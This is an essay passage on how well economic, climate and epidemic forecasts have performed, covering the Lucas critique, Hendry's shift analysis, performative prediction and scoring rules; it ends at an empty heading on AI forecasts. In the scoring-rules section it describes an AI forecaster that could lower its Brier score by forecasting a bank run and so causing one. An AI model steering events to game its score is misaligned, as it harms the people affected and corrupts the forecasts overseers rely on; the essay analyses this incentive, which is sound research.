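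Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2001. The average private forecast in each of many countries had predicted, in total, two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year ahead. Loungani, Zidong An and João Jalles extended the study in 2018 to 63 countries and the years 1992 to 2014. By April of the year before, the average forecast had predicted 5 of 153 recessions. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones, so the public institutions' larger staffs and models didn't help them predict recessions.

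About 11% of the years were recessions, assuming all 63 countries had figures for every year. Never predicting a recession would have been right 89% of the time, and the average forecast almost never predicted one. As with other rare events, forecasts can score well on average while failing to warn of recessions.

The count is a little unfair to the forecasters, because most of them published a single growth figure and no probability. A forecaster who sees an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of a 2% fall will publish the average, which is growth of 2%. Readers can't tell from the published figure that this forecaster thinks a recession is about twice as likely as usual. But this can't excuse the whole record. An and colleagues found that forecasters did lower their figures as a recession approached, but so slowly that they missed its size by a wide margin until the year was nearly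 over. By then the evidence was in the monthly statistics, and a well-calibrated forecaster's average would have been negative.

Forecast errors were much larger in the financial crisis of 2008. In November 2007, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that American output would grow by 2.6% over 2008, but it fell by about 3%. Most large models at the time did not represent in detail how trouble at banks could spread to the rest of the economy, so no ordinary inputs would have led them to predict the crash.

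Policymakers at the Federal Reserve underestimated inflation in both 2021 and 2022. Their median forecast for 2021 was 1.8%, and inflation exceeded 5%. In December 2021 their median forecast for 2022 was 2.6%, and inflation exceeded 5% again. These forecasts are policymakers' own judgments, informed by models and staff forecasts. In Britain, inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%. Wrong inputs caused some of the error, because no economic model could have been expected to predict that Russia would invade Ukraine and drive up the price of gas. But inflation was already well above forecast before the invasion, so the invasion can't explain all of it.

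### Error bands, averages and the Bernanke review

In 1974, Haitovsky and his co-authors urged forecasters to publish probabilities as soon as it became technically possible. The Bank of England began to do so for inflation in 1996 with its fan charts, in which shaded bands widen into the future. The whole shaded area is meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Bands make it possible to check calibration. If a 90% band is well calibrated, two outcomes in 20 independent forecasts should fall outside it on average, and there is only about a 4% chance of five or more. Quarterly forecasts overlap, so 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. Forecasters also usually set the width of the bands from past errors, so after a long calm the bands will be too narrow for a crisis.

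Many institutions now average forecasts from several models. Zarnowitz found that a group's average forecast was more accurate over time than the forecasts of most of its members. Averaging helps less when the forecasts' errors are more correlated. For two unbiased and equally accurate forecasts, it removes 40% of the squared error if the correlation is 0.2, but only 10% if it is 0.8. Averaging is therefore an easy way to reduce ordinary errors, but it helps least before a recession, when nearly all forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

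After the inflation surge, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, though other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly. He was more critical of the Bank's tools. The software was out of date, the main model had serious shortcomings, and staff relied on laborious manual adjustments to get sensible results. Half a century earlier, the Wharton model's unemployment forecasts had also needed manual adjustments.

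Bernanke made twelve recommendations. He wanted the Bank to rebuild its models and to replace the fan charts, which he thought gave the public little information about the risks that mattered, with scenarios, such as what would happen to inflation and interest rates if wages kept rising quickly. He also wanted staff to report large errors regularly and trace their sources, especially errors that wrong assumptions about inputs such as energy prices couldn't explain. This would make comparing ex ante and ex post forecasts a routine part of their work.

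The Bank has since adopted some of this. Its May 2025 Monetary Policy Report set out two scenarios beside the central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Scenarios make a forecaster's reasoning easier to follow and prepare people for more than one future. But without probabilities, they are harder to score than fan charts.

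## Why large models failed when policy and behaviour changed

A model can forecast next quarter's inflation well and still be wrong about what a new policy will do. Its equations describe how people spent, hired and set prices in the past, and people may change those habits when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), applied it to household spending, business investment and the Phillips curve, which is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In the large models of the time, a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

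### A trade-off that vanishes when a government uses it

Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by 0.5 points. Lucas's explanation for such a link is that a firm that sees its own price rise can't tell at first whether customers want more of its product or all prices are rising, so it produces more. With u for unemployment, π for inflation and πᵉ for expected inflation, all in per cent,

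u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

For many years people expect 2% inflation, and the actual rate varies between 1% and 3%. With πᵉ fixed at 2, the formula becomes

u = 6 − 0.5π,

and an economist who fits a line to the data will find exactly that. The line predicts 3% unemployment at 6% inflation, a fall of 2 points. The government then raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there, and each year people close half the gap between what they expected and what they see.

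| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment, fitted line | Unemployment, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The line is exactly right in the first year, so an early check on the new policy would have suggested that the line still held. Lucas noted that real Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his day and then missed the shift that followed. If the government later returns to 2% inflation while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%, not the 5% the line predicts.

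The economist could not have found the problem in the original data. While people expected 2% inflation, unemployment would have followed the same line whether it depended on inflation or only on unexpected inflation. Another century of data from the same conditions would have made the economist more confident without revealing the problem.

Economists had in fact looked for this problem. They ran most of the major models with permanently higher inflation, and the models still showed a lasting fall in unemployment. Lucas replied that these tests were beside the point. Suppose that when inflation rises above 2%, half of the rise usually disappears by the next year, and people know this. If last year's inflation was π₋₁, they expect 1 + 0.5π₋₁, and the data follow

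u = 5.5 − 0.5π + 0.25π₋₁.

In this equation, holding inflation at 6% keeps unemployment at 4% permanently. But once people notice that inflation no longer falls back, they expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, compares the problem to American football. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and near its own end it usually kicks the ball away on the fourth. Anyone who has watched a season can predict that kick without understanding the game. If the league allowed six downs, the team would stop kicking on the fourth, and the season's record would no longer predict what it does on that down.

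The error can also make a policy look weaker than it is. The standard method treated a tax credit for business investment as permanent, but firms that know a credit is temporary hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he expected that treating delays more realistically would reduce that figure.

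Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. He gave part of the credit to the forecasters, who kept correcting the constants in their equations, and he argued that this success was no evidence about the long run. If an equation's constant drifts at random, typically by 0.2 points a quarter, a forecaster who corrects it every quarter will stay close to the truth. Without corrections, the typical drift over 100 quarters is 0.2 × √100, or 2 points.

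### What the models had implied for the 1970s

Two years later, Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, described the 1970s as "econometric failure on a grand scale". They were criticising Keynesian models, in which governments can reduce unemployment by spending more or expanding the money supply. According to Lucas and Sargent, the models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could sustain 4% unemployment with 4% inflation. Policy in the 1970s was on average more inflationary than that, so the models implied that the decade would have the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but it had the highest since the 1930s. Inflation reached 12% in late 1974 and passed 14% in early 1980, and unemployment reached 9% in 1975.

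Lucas and Sargent combined the trade-off in the models with the inflation that occurred, rather than scoring a set of published forecasts. They exempted very short-term forecasts from their criticism. The models were wrong about the direction of the change in unemployment as well as its size, because in them higher inflation meant lower unemployment. The error in direction remains even if the forecast of 4% unemployment is treated as conditional on 4% inflation, a condition that the 1970s didn't meet.

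The failure doesn't by itself show that Lucas had found the cause. He and Sargent conceded that nobody had yet built a successful model on their principles with as much detail as the Federal Reserve's. Their early, smaller models fitted past data about as well as the Keynesian ones did. They took this as proof that a good fit is no reason to trust a model for policy advice, a conclusion that also applies to their own models.

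### The Keynesian replies

The builders of the large models admitted that they had done badly but gave a different reason. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues trace their replies through papers, interviews and letters in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*. Lawrence Klein argued that the models had lacked a proper account of energy and food. When he gave the Wharton model an ordinary change in taxes or spending, it produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein tested seven explanations in his company DRI's model, including changes in monetary policy, taxes and spending, farm prices and price controls. Only an energy crisis reproduced both the high inflation and high unemployment.

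Oil prices did jump after October 1973, so this was a plausible explanation. However, Klein and Eckstein already knew the outcome their simulations had to match. A simulation with fixed equations also can't show what happens when people change their behaviour, so it can't rule out Lucas's explanation. American inflation and unemployment had also risen together in 1970, three years before the oil shock.

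Other Keynesians tested whether the equations had changed. Alan Blinder found no statistically significant break between 1955 and 1987 in how inflation depended on its own past values. Olivier Blanchard examined the period after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker tightened policy and announced that it would target the money supply. He re-estimated DRI's Phillips curve, adding one year of data at a time after 1978, and its coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. The link between short-term and long-term interest rates did change, as Lucas would have expected.

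The output lost in reducing inflation was a better test, because economists had estimated it beforehand. If people expect lower inflation as soon as policy changes, inflation can fall with little or no loss of output. Robert Gordon and Stephen King estimated from data up to 1980 that lowering inflation by one percentage point would mean losing about 4.3% of a year's output. Three later studies found that the Volcker disinflation reduced output by about as much as estimates from the late 1970s had implied.

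Bennett McCallum objected that the critique applies only if people believe the new policy, and many may have doubted that the Federal Reserve would persist. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the critique hard to refute, since disbelief can explain any case in which behaviour stays the same. The explanation would be more convincing with evidence from the time that people doubted the policy.

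The stability tests don't support the trade-off of the 1960s either, because economists were testing a corrected equation. By the time of the Volcker disinflation, model builders had added expected inflation to their Phillips curves, following an argument that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had made in the late 1960s. The Federal Reserve's model builders did this in 1974.

In letters to Stanley Fischer, a Keynesian critic, Lucas distinguished the claim that changing behaviour is a serious problem for anyone who uses these models to compare policies from the claim that it caused most of the forecast errors of the 1970s. Lucas wrote of a "mountain of evidence" that changing behaviour was important. Fischer answered that this evidence consisted of examples, not demonstrations, and that nobody he knew of had connected the bad forecasts to Lucas's critique.

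Goutsmedt and colleagues reject the usual account, in which the critique was an unanswerable logical argument that ended the Keynesian models. They find no clear-cut evidence that it explains the 1970s, but they also say the replies did not defeat it. In an earlier version, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) note that some official institutions, including the French Treasury, still use models that are open to the objection. The case for Lucas's general warning is therefore much stronger than the case for his account of that decade. A model user has to ask how much behaviour will change in the case at hand, and may not find the answer in past data.

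### Assumptions that the data could not check

Lucas worried that correct equations would stop holding when policy changed, but Christopher Sims doubted that economists could have found the correct equations in the first place. Data on prices and sales alone don't show how buyers respond to price, because every sale also depends on the sellers. Economists therefore look for something that affects only buyers or only sellers. A frost in Brazil damages the coffee crop but doesn't change Americans' taste for coffee, so the drop in sales after a frost seems to show how buyers respond to a higher price. Economists say that this kind of assumption, that the frost affects only supply, identifies the demand equation.

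Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called the identification of the large models "incredible". Americans who read about a frost in coffee-growing regions may stock up before the price rises, so the frost affects demand as well as supply. Suppose the price rises by 20% and sales fall by 4%. If nobody stockpiled, the higher price cut sales by 4%. If stockpiling added 6%, the higher price alone would have cut them by 10%. From the same data, an economist could predict that a tax raising the price of coffee by 20% would cut sales by 4% or by 10%, depending on what they assumed about stockpiling.

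A large model needs many assumptions like this. One version of the FRB-MIT-Penn model had over 90 inputs that its builders treated as unaffected by the rest of the economy. Sims thought many of the inputs were treated this way by default. The builders took export volumes and farm prices as given because explaining them would have required a lot of extra work. They did the same with the Federal Reserve's interest rate on loans to banks because it was a policy choice, although the Federal Reserve sets it partly in response to the economy. Most of the model's equations contained no more than six or eight variables. The builders decided which variables to leave out of each equation separately, and omissions that look sensible individually can be unreasonable together.

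Sims (1982) described most of these restrictions as simplifications that modellers had chosen to avoid conflicting with the data. A good fit therefore can't confirm them. Sims still thought the models were useful for forecasting and for some policy analysis, whereas Lucas and Sargent said they were of no value in guiding policy. As Christiano (2012) explains, Sims proposed an alternative, the vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. Modellers don't have to decide in advance which variables belong in which equation, but they need a lot of data. With six variables and four quarters of each, the system has 150 coefficients to estimate, including the constants.

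### When the long-run average moves

David Hendry and Mike Clements explained in the 1990s why forecasts fail badly at certain times. Hendry (2020), in *A Short History of Macro-econometric Modelling*, argues that omitted variables, mismeasured data and mistaken theory would rarely cause systematic failure if the economy's long-run averages did not change. A model with all these faults would forecast about as well as it had fitted the past. The serious failures come when an average shifts unexpectedly, because most models keep predicting a return to the old one.

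One of Hendry's simulations uses an equation that is exactly right until the forecasts begin. Leaving out random noise and outside influences, it is

y = 10 + 0.8y₋₁,

where y₋₁ is the previous value of y. The long-run average is 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. Then the 0.8 falls to 0.4 without the forecaster's knowledge, and the average drops to 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7.

| Period after the change | Actual value | Forecast from the old equation | Forecast of "no change" |
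|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 22 | 34 | 30 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 22 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 18.8 |

Both methods miss the drop at first. The "no change" forecast then catches up because it starts from the latest value, while the old equation keeps predicting a recovery towards 50. This can explain how Nelson's simple equations beat the FRB-MIT-Penn model, and why that result doesn't show that the model's theory was wrong.

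A bad model can also keep forecasting well after a large change. In another of Hendry's simulations, the constant rises from 10 to 50, the coefficient on the previous value falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and an outside influence adds 10 on average. The long-run average stays at 100, because (10 + 10)/0.2 and (50 + 10)/0.6 are equal. Hendry forecast this series with an equation that left out the outside influence and used coefficients from the old data. The forecasts showed no sign of failure, but using the equation to predict the effect of a new policy would have given badly wrong answers.

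Hendry concludes that economists weren't justified in abandoning the Keynesian models because of the models' forecasts after the oil crises. Similarly, nobody blamed Newton's laws when an exploding oxygen tank kept Apollo 13 from reaching the Moon on schedule in 1970. The comparison is a little generous to the large models, since physicists had tested Newton's laws in thousands of other settings, while the model builders had mostly one country's recent history. Hendry also applies the Lucas critique to Lucas's own approach, which assumes that people forecast as well as their information allows. When an average shifts without warning, people's expectations are wrong too until they learn the new average.

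The "no change" forecast recovers only because the forecaster updates it every period. Before the change, either method would have given a forecast of 50 for period 4. A simple rule's good record one quarter ahead is therefore weak evidence for using it, or anything else, to make a single forecast thirty years ahead.

### Five questions for a model of an untested event

These disputes suggest questions to ask about any large model of something that has never happened. Readers can ask the modeller most of them long before the outcome is known.

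1. Which equations has someone tested separately, on data that the modeller didn't use to fit them? Errors in different equations can cancel, so a good overall result isn't enough. Cooper's stability tests, for example, exposed many equations that had stopped fitting. If one essential equation has no test of its own, the final forecast is at least as uncertain as that equation.
2. Which equations did the modeller fit under the regime that the event would end? The Phillips curve came from years when people expected low inflation, and its users applied it to a policy that would change what they expected. Similarly, growth equations come from economies in which people did nearly all the research.
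3. How many free choices did the modeller have? The count should include omitted variables, inputs taken as given and corrections by hand. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 versions of a model. If each version had a 1% chance of matching the past by luck, about ten would match it.
4. How far does the answer move under other choices that are just as defensible? A modeller who reports only one version hides this uncertainty, even if that version comes with an error band.
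5. Does the model beat a simple rule on new data, at a horizon close to the one that matters? A model that loses may still be the better guide to a policy's effects, but its users then need some other evidence that its equations are right.

Even a two-input model can give very different answers under reasonable choices. Suppose that a new source of energy will replace gas once its cost has fallen far enough. If the cost must fall to 1/F of today's level and drops by a share d each year, the wait is

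ln F / −ln(1 − d) years.

A modeller who assumes a tenfold fall at 10% a year will publish an estimate of 22 years. If experts would also accept anything from a fivefold to a twentyfold fall, at 5% to 15% a year, the estimate could be anywhere from about 10 to 58 years.

| | Cost drops 15% a year | Cost drops 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold fall needed | 10 years | 31 years |
| Twentyfold fall needed | 18 years | 58 years |

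Adding detail to the model narrows this range only if the detail includes evidence about F or d. A hundred more equations for factories, wages and power lines might make the figure of 22 years look more scientific, but if the modeller also has to guess their coefficients, the true range may be wider than 10 to 58 years.

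## Scoring forecasts that change what they predict

People change their behaviour in response to forecasts as well as policies. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors, and so many of them withdraw their money that it fails, although it would have survived without the rumour.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. A self-defeating forecast, which he calls a "suicidal prophecy", leads people to act in ways that prevent the event. His definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is too narrow for scoring because it excludes forecasts that are correct at first but still influence the outcome. For example, a forecaster might correctly give a bank a 90% chance of failing, and announcing the forecast might raise that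 chance to 95%.

Such forecasts can also create misleading evidence. Merton describes white American trade unionists who regarded Black workers as strikebreakers and so kept them out of their unions. After the First World War, many of the excluded workers were unemployed and took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists saw this as proof that they had been right. But in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. A scorer who looked only at the excluded workers would have marked the unionists' prediction correct.

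### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people can react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election polls from the same year showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this reaction in advance.

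Let P be the published probability of a war and R(P) the true probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose governments try harder to keep the peace when the forecast is worse, so that

R(P) = 0.5 − 0.4P.

Publishing a forecast of 50% lowers the true probability to 30%, while publishing 30% leaves it at 38%, so neither forecast is accurate. The forecast that remains accurate after publication is the solution to P = 0.5 − 0.4P, which is 0.5/1.4, or 35.7%.

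A fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. At P = 0, R can't be below P, and at P = 1 it can't be above P, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once. Palacio-Vera writes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that it is enough for the quantities to stay within limits and the reactions to be continuous.

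Real reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. If a government sends peacekeepers only when the forecast is at least 30%, the risk of war might be 50% when the forecast is below that threshold and 10% otherwise, so no single forecast would be correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get around this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. Across many similar cases, the forecaster could announce 29% in half and 30% in the rest. War would break out in about 30% of cases, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who grouped 29% and 30% together. But the true risk in each case would be either 50% or 10%, and the forecasts would be useless for telling which.

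The forecaster also has to know R, including how many people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone finding it. He argues that this matters less when many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, because they learn from their mistakes. When nearly everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, the main obstacle is that people may not believe the forecaster. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole market economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

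Repeated cases can replace some of this knowledge. With Perdomo's method, a forecaster can learn from outcomes without knowing R, but the error falls with the inverse square root of the number of cases, so cutting it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many cases. A hospital can collect that many, but transformative AI will arrive at most once.

### Why proper scores reward the wrong forecast

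Even a forecaster who knows the fixed point has a reason not to report it. With R for the true probability after publication, the expected Brier score is

(P − R)² + R(1 − R).

When the forecast has no influence, the last term is constant and an honest forecast gets the best score. Here the forecaster can also reduce the last term by pushing R away from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Substituting R = 0.5 − 0.4P gives 0.5 − 1.4P + 1.8P², which is lowest at P = 1.4/3.6, or 38.9%.

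| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30.0% | 38.0% | 0.2420 |
| 35.7% (fixed point) | 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| 38.9% (best score) | 34.4% | 0.2278 |
| 45.0% | 32.0% | 0.2345 |

The best-scoring forecast is 4.4 percentage points too high. The log score doesn't help much, since its best report is 38.8%.

Under the Brier score, the error in the best report equals the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%, unless the best report is 0% or 100%. In this case that is 0.4 × 11.1, or 4.4 points. The error can therefore be larger for rarer events. Suppose the risk is 14% − 0.4P, and never below zero. The fixed point is 10%, but the forecaster gets the best score by publishing 18.9%, which lowers the true risk to 6.4%. The published figure is then nearly three times the true risk. The exaggeration makes the disaster less likely,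 so the public may benefit, but anyone using the figure to decide how much to spend on protection will spend too much.

Influence can create more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the true probability after publication is

R(P) = P − 1.5(P − 0.1)(P − 0.6)(P − 0.9).

If the forecast probability of a run on the bank is 10%, 60% or 90%, publishing it makes it correct. Publishing 10% or 90% gives the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the bank will probably survive in the first case and fail in the second. The lowest, and therefore best, expected score is 0.054, which comes from announcing that a run is certain and so making it 94.6% likely. A system trained only to minimise its Brier score would therefore have an incentive to make the bank fail by forecasting a run.

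In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, or finding the pattern in events, from steering, or changing events to make them easier to predict. A good score can't show which of the two produced it.

### When a different scoring rule helps

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score guarantees that a fixed point (a report equal to the probability it produces) scores best, even when there is only one fixed point. Under mild assumptions about how influence varies, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

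For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the strength of the influence. Their rule's penalties grow exponentially with the forecast. In the war example, a version designed to keep the error to one percentage point leads the forecaster to report 35% when the true probability is 36%. But it also penalizes a small mistake near 67% nearly 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has such lopsided penalties. A person paid by such a rule might earn millions for care at one probability and a few cents at another.

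With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. This affects forecasts of a date, since each possible year is a separate outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using a version of the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, about the same as putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. Because the cases were artificial, the figure is weak evidence of how large the error is in practice.

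Chan (2022) also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with yes-or-no predictions and audits. Such results depend on how the model represents a forecast's influence, and a scorer seldom knows how that influence works for a real event.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the effect of the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction stable if no other prediction would do better on the outcomes that the first one produces, and optimal if it does best when each prediction is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. Under a strictly proper score, a probability forecast is stable when it is honest, meaning that it matches the forecaster's belief about how likely the event is once the forecast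 is published. In the war example, 35.7% is stable and 38.9% is optimal.

A forecaster can reach a stable prediction by repeatedly publishing the true rate observed after the last forecast. If a forecast of 50% leads to a true rate of 30%, the forecaster next publishes 30%, then 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, approaching 35.7%. The forecasts converge because each change in the forecast shifts the true rate by a smaller amount. If the reaction were R = 1.1 − 1.2P, starting at 60% would lead to 38%, then 64.4%, then 32.7%, with wider swings each time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of procedures that learn from each new outcome also settles on stable predictions.

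Prediction markets can help for a similar reason. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little effect on the price, the market settles near a fixed point, since nobody gains much by trying to steer events. This doesn't help with a famous forecaster whose statements alone move public opinion.

The simplest way to keep a forecast from influencing its outcome is to seal it until the outcome is known. A sealed forecast can be scored normally, but nobody can act on it in the meantime. A forecaster with several similar forecasts could seal a random half and publish the rest, but someone who issues one major forecast a decade can't do this.

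### Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A forecaster can also make a conditional forecast, such as "if governments do not send peacekeepers, the chance of war is 50%". The scorer scores it only if the condition holds. Boeken and colleagues describe how to turn any ordinary scoring rule into one for conditional forecasts.

This throws away outcomes, and it lets forecasters protect themselves by choosing conditions that probably won't be met. To prevent this, a scorer can ask for three probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that governments stay out, a 50% chance of war if they stay out and a 20% chance of war if they intervene. These imply a 38% chance of war overall. Whatever happens, the scorer can grade the 60% and one of the two conditional forecasts.

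A good conditional forecast doesn't show a policy's effect. Governments may withhold peacekeepers only from disputes that already look harmless, so a low rate of war in those disputes doesn't mean that peacekeepers are useless.

Decision markets use conditional forecasts to choose between options. Traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the organisers take the option with the best predicted outcome and cancel the bets on the others. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that when decisions depend on the forecasts, an expert may do best by misreporting.

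Suppose a town can build one of two flood defences. An expert knows that the first has a 50% chance of working and the second only 10%. If she says so, the town builds the first, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead gives the first a 5% chance, the town builds the second, and her expected score improves to 0.09. She gains by steering the town to the worse defence because its failure is easier to predict.

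Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the decision maker could remove this incentive by randomising. The town could build the defence with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, then divide the expert's score by the probability of the choice it made. The expected total is

0.9 × (score for one ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other ÷ 0.1),

which is the sum of the two scores, whichever defence she ranks first. She can no longer gain by changing the decision, so she does best by being honest about both.

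To get honest forecasts, the town sometimes has to build the worse defence, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 46%. Luck also affects the scoring more, because the score for the less favoured defence is multiplied by 10. Reducing the chance of building that defence to 1% would raise the multiplier to 100.

A government could not reasonably decide by lottery whether to allow something that might kill millions of people. It could randomise smaller decisions, such as which AI systems get an extra inspection. That would produce fair scores for forecasts of what inspectors find, but it wouldn't test forecasts of a catastrophe.

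### Climate projections with the actual inputs

Climate projections can influence emissions, but the physics of warming doesn't depend on whether anyone believes a projection. A scorer can therefore judge a model's physics separately from the emissions the modeller assumed, much as economists do with ex post forecasts.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Without rerunning the old models, they compared the warming each one produced per unit of forcing with the warming per unit of forcing observed since publication. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

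On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four had too much warming and three had too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. "Consistent" means the 95% interval for the difference between projection and observation includes zero, so an uncertain projection passes more easily than a precise one.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which he presented to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. But its forcing grew 27% faster than the forcing estimated from observations, largely because he had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Correcting for that difference (1.54 / 1.27) leaves an overestimate of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

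The correction made some successful projections look worse, as their skill scores against a baseline of "no change" in temperature show.

| Projection | Skill on temperature over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low-emissions scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |
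| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The two 1970 models ignored the delay in warming while the oceans absorb heat, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. These errors partly cancelled, so the temperatures came out about right. The ranges around individual scores are wide, from −0.26 to 0.90 for Mitchell's corrected score, but the cancelling errors explain why the average skill didn't rise.

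The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. That is reasonable when forcing rises steadily, but in Hansen's low-emissions scenario forcing stopped rising after 2000, while actual forcing continued to rise. Hausfather and colleagues treat the poor corrected score there as a limitation of the method. The correction therefore works best when the modeller's assumptions about forcing were only moderately wrong.

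"No change" was a harder baseline to beat for global temperature than it may seem, because scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. The study is good evidence that a model can forecast a long-run response well even when its author can't predict what people will do. It is weaker evidence about models whose equations include people's reactions.

### Scenarios for COVID-19

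Epidemic forecasts can change what they predict, because people who hear that infections will rise may stay at home. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under stated assumptions. These scenarios usually combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccination coverage (70% or 80% of the population) and how easily a new variant spread.

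Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, 2023) evaluated 14 rounds of public projections made between February 2021 and November 2022. They first checked the scenarios' assumptions about 28 factors. They had enough data to judge 19, and for 14 of those the true value lay between the two assumed levels for most of the period. Variants not included in the scenarios disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds. On average, scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before such a variant took over.

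They then scored the projections only for weeks before an unexpected variant took over, using the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same, for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to "no change" | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
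| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The error measure penalises both misses and wide ranges, and a figure below 1 means the combined projection did better. The combined projection clearly beat a forecast of "no change", but its ranges were too narrow, and it did worse than the four-week forecasts. The comparison favoured those forecasts because they had more recent data for most of the period. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that it also favoured the projection, because they picked the best scenarios afterwards, while the four-week forecasters had only one attempt.

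The projections were weakest when people most needed a warning, identifying only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising. They also missed the timing and size of the 2021 Delta wave, although the assumptions about how easily the variant spread were right. Howerton and colleagues think the projections missed the wave partly because people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer.

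If the models were good and the chosen scenarios were the most realistic, those scenarios should have given the best projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the others, a projection did well even though its assumptions were wrong. A forecaster who could choose the "right" scenario after seeing the outcome would take credit for all of these projections.

If the forecasts influenced the outcome, they most likely did so through measures such as closures and distancing. Howerton and colleagues had no adequate data on these measures, so they also couldn't check the assumptions about them. They suggest that rerunning the models with corrected assumptions might test the models better, but someone would still have to measure how people had behaved.

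### AI forecasts after the 2026 pauses

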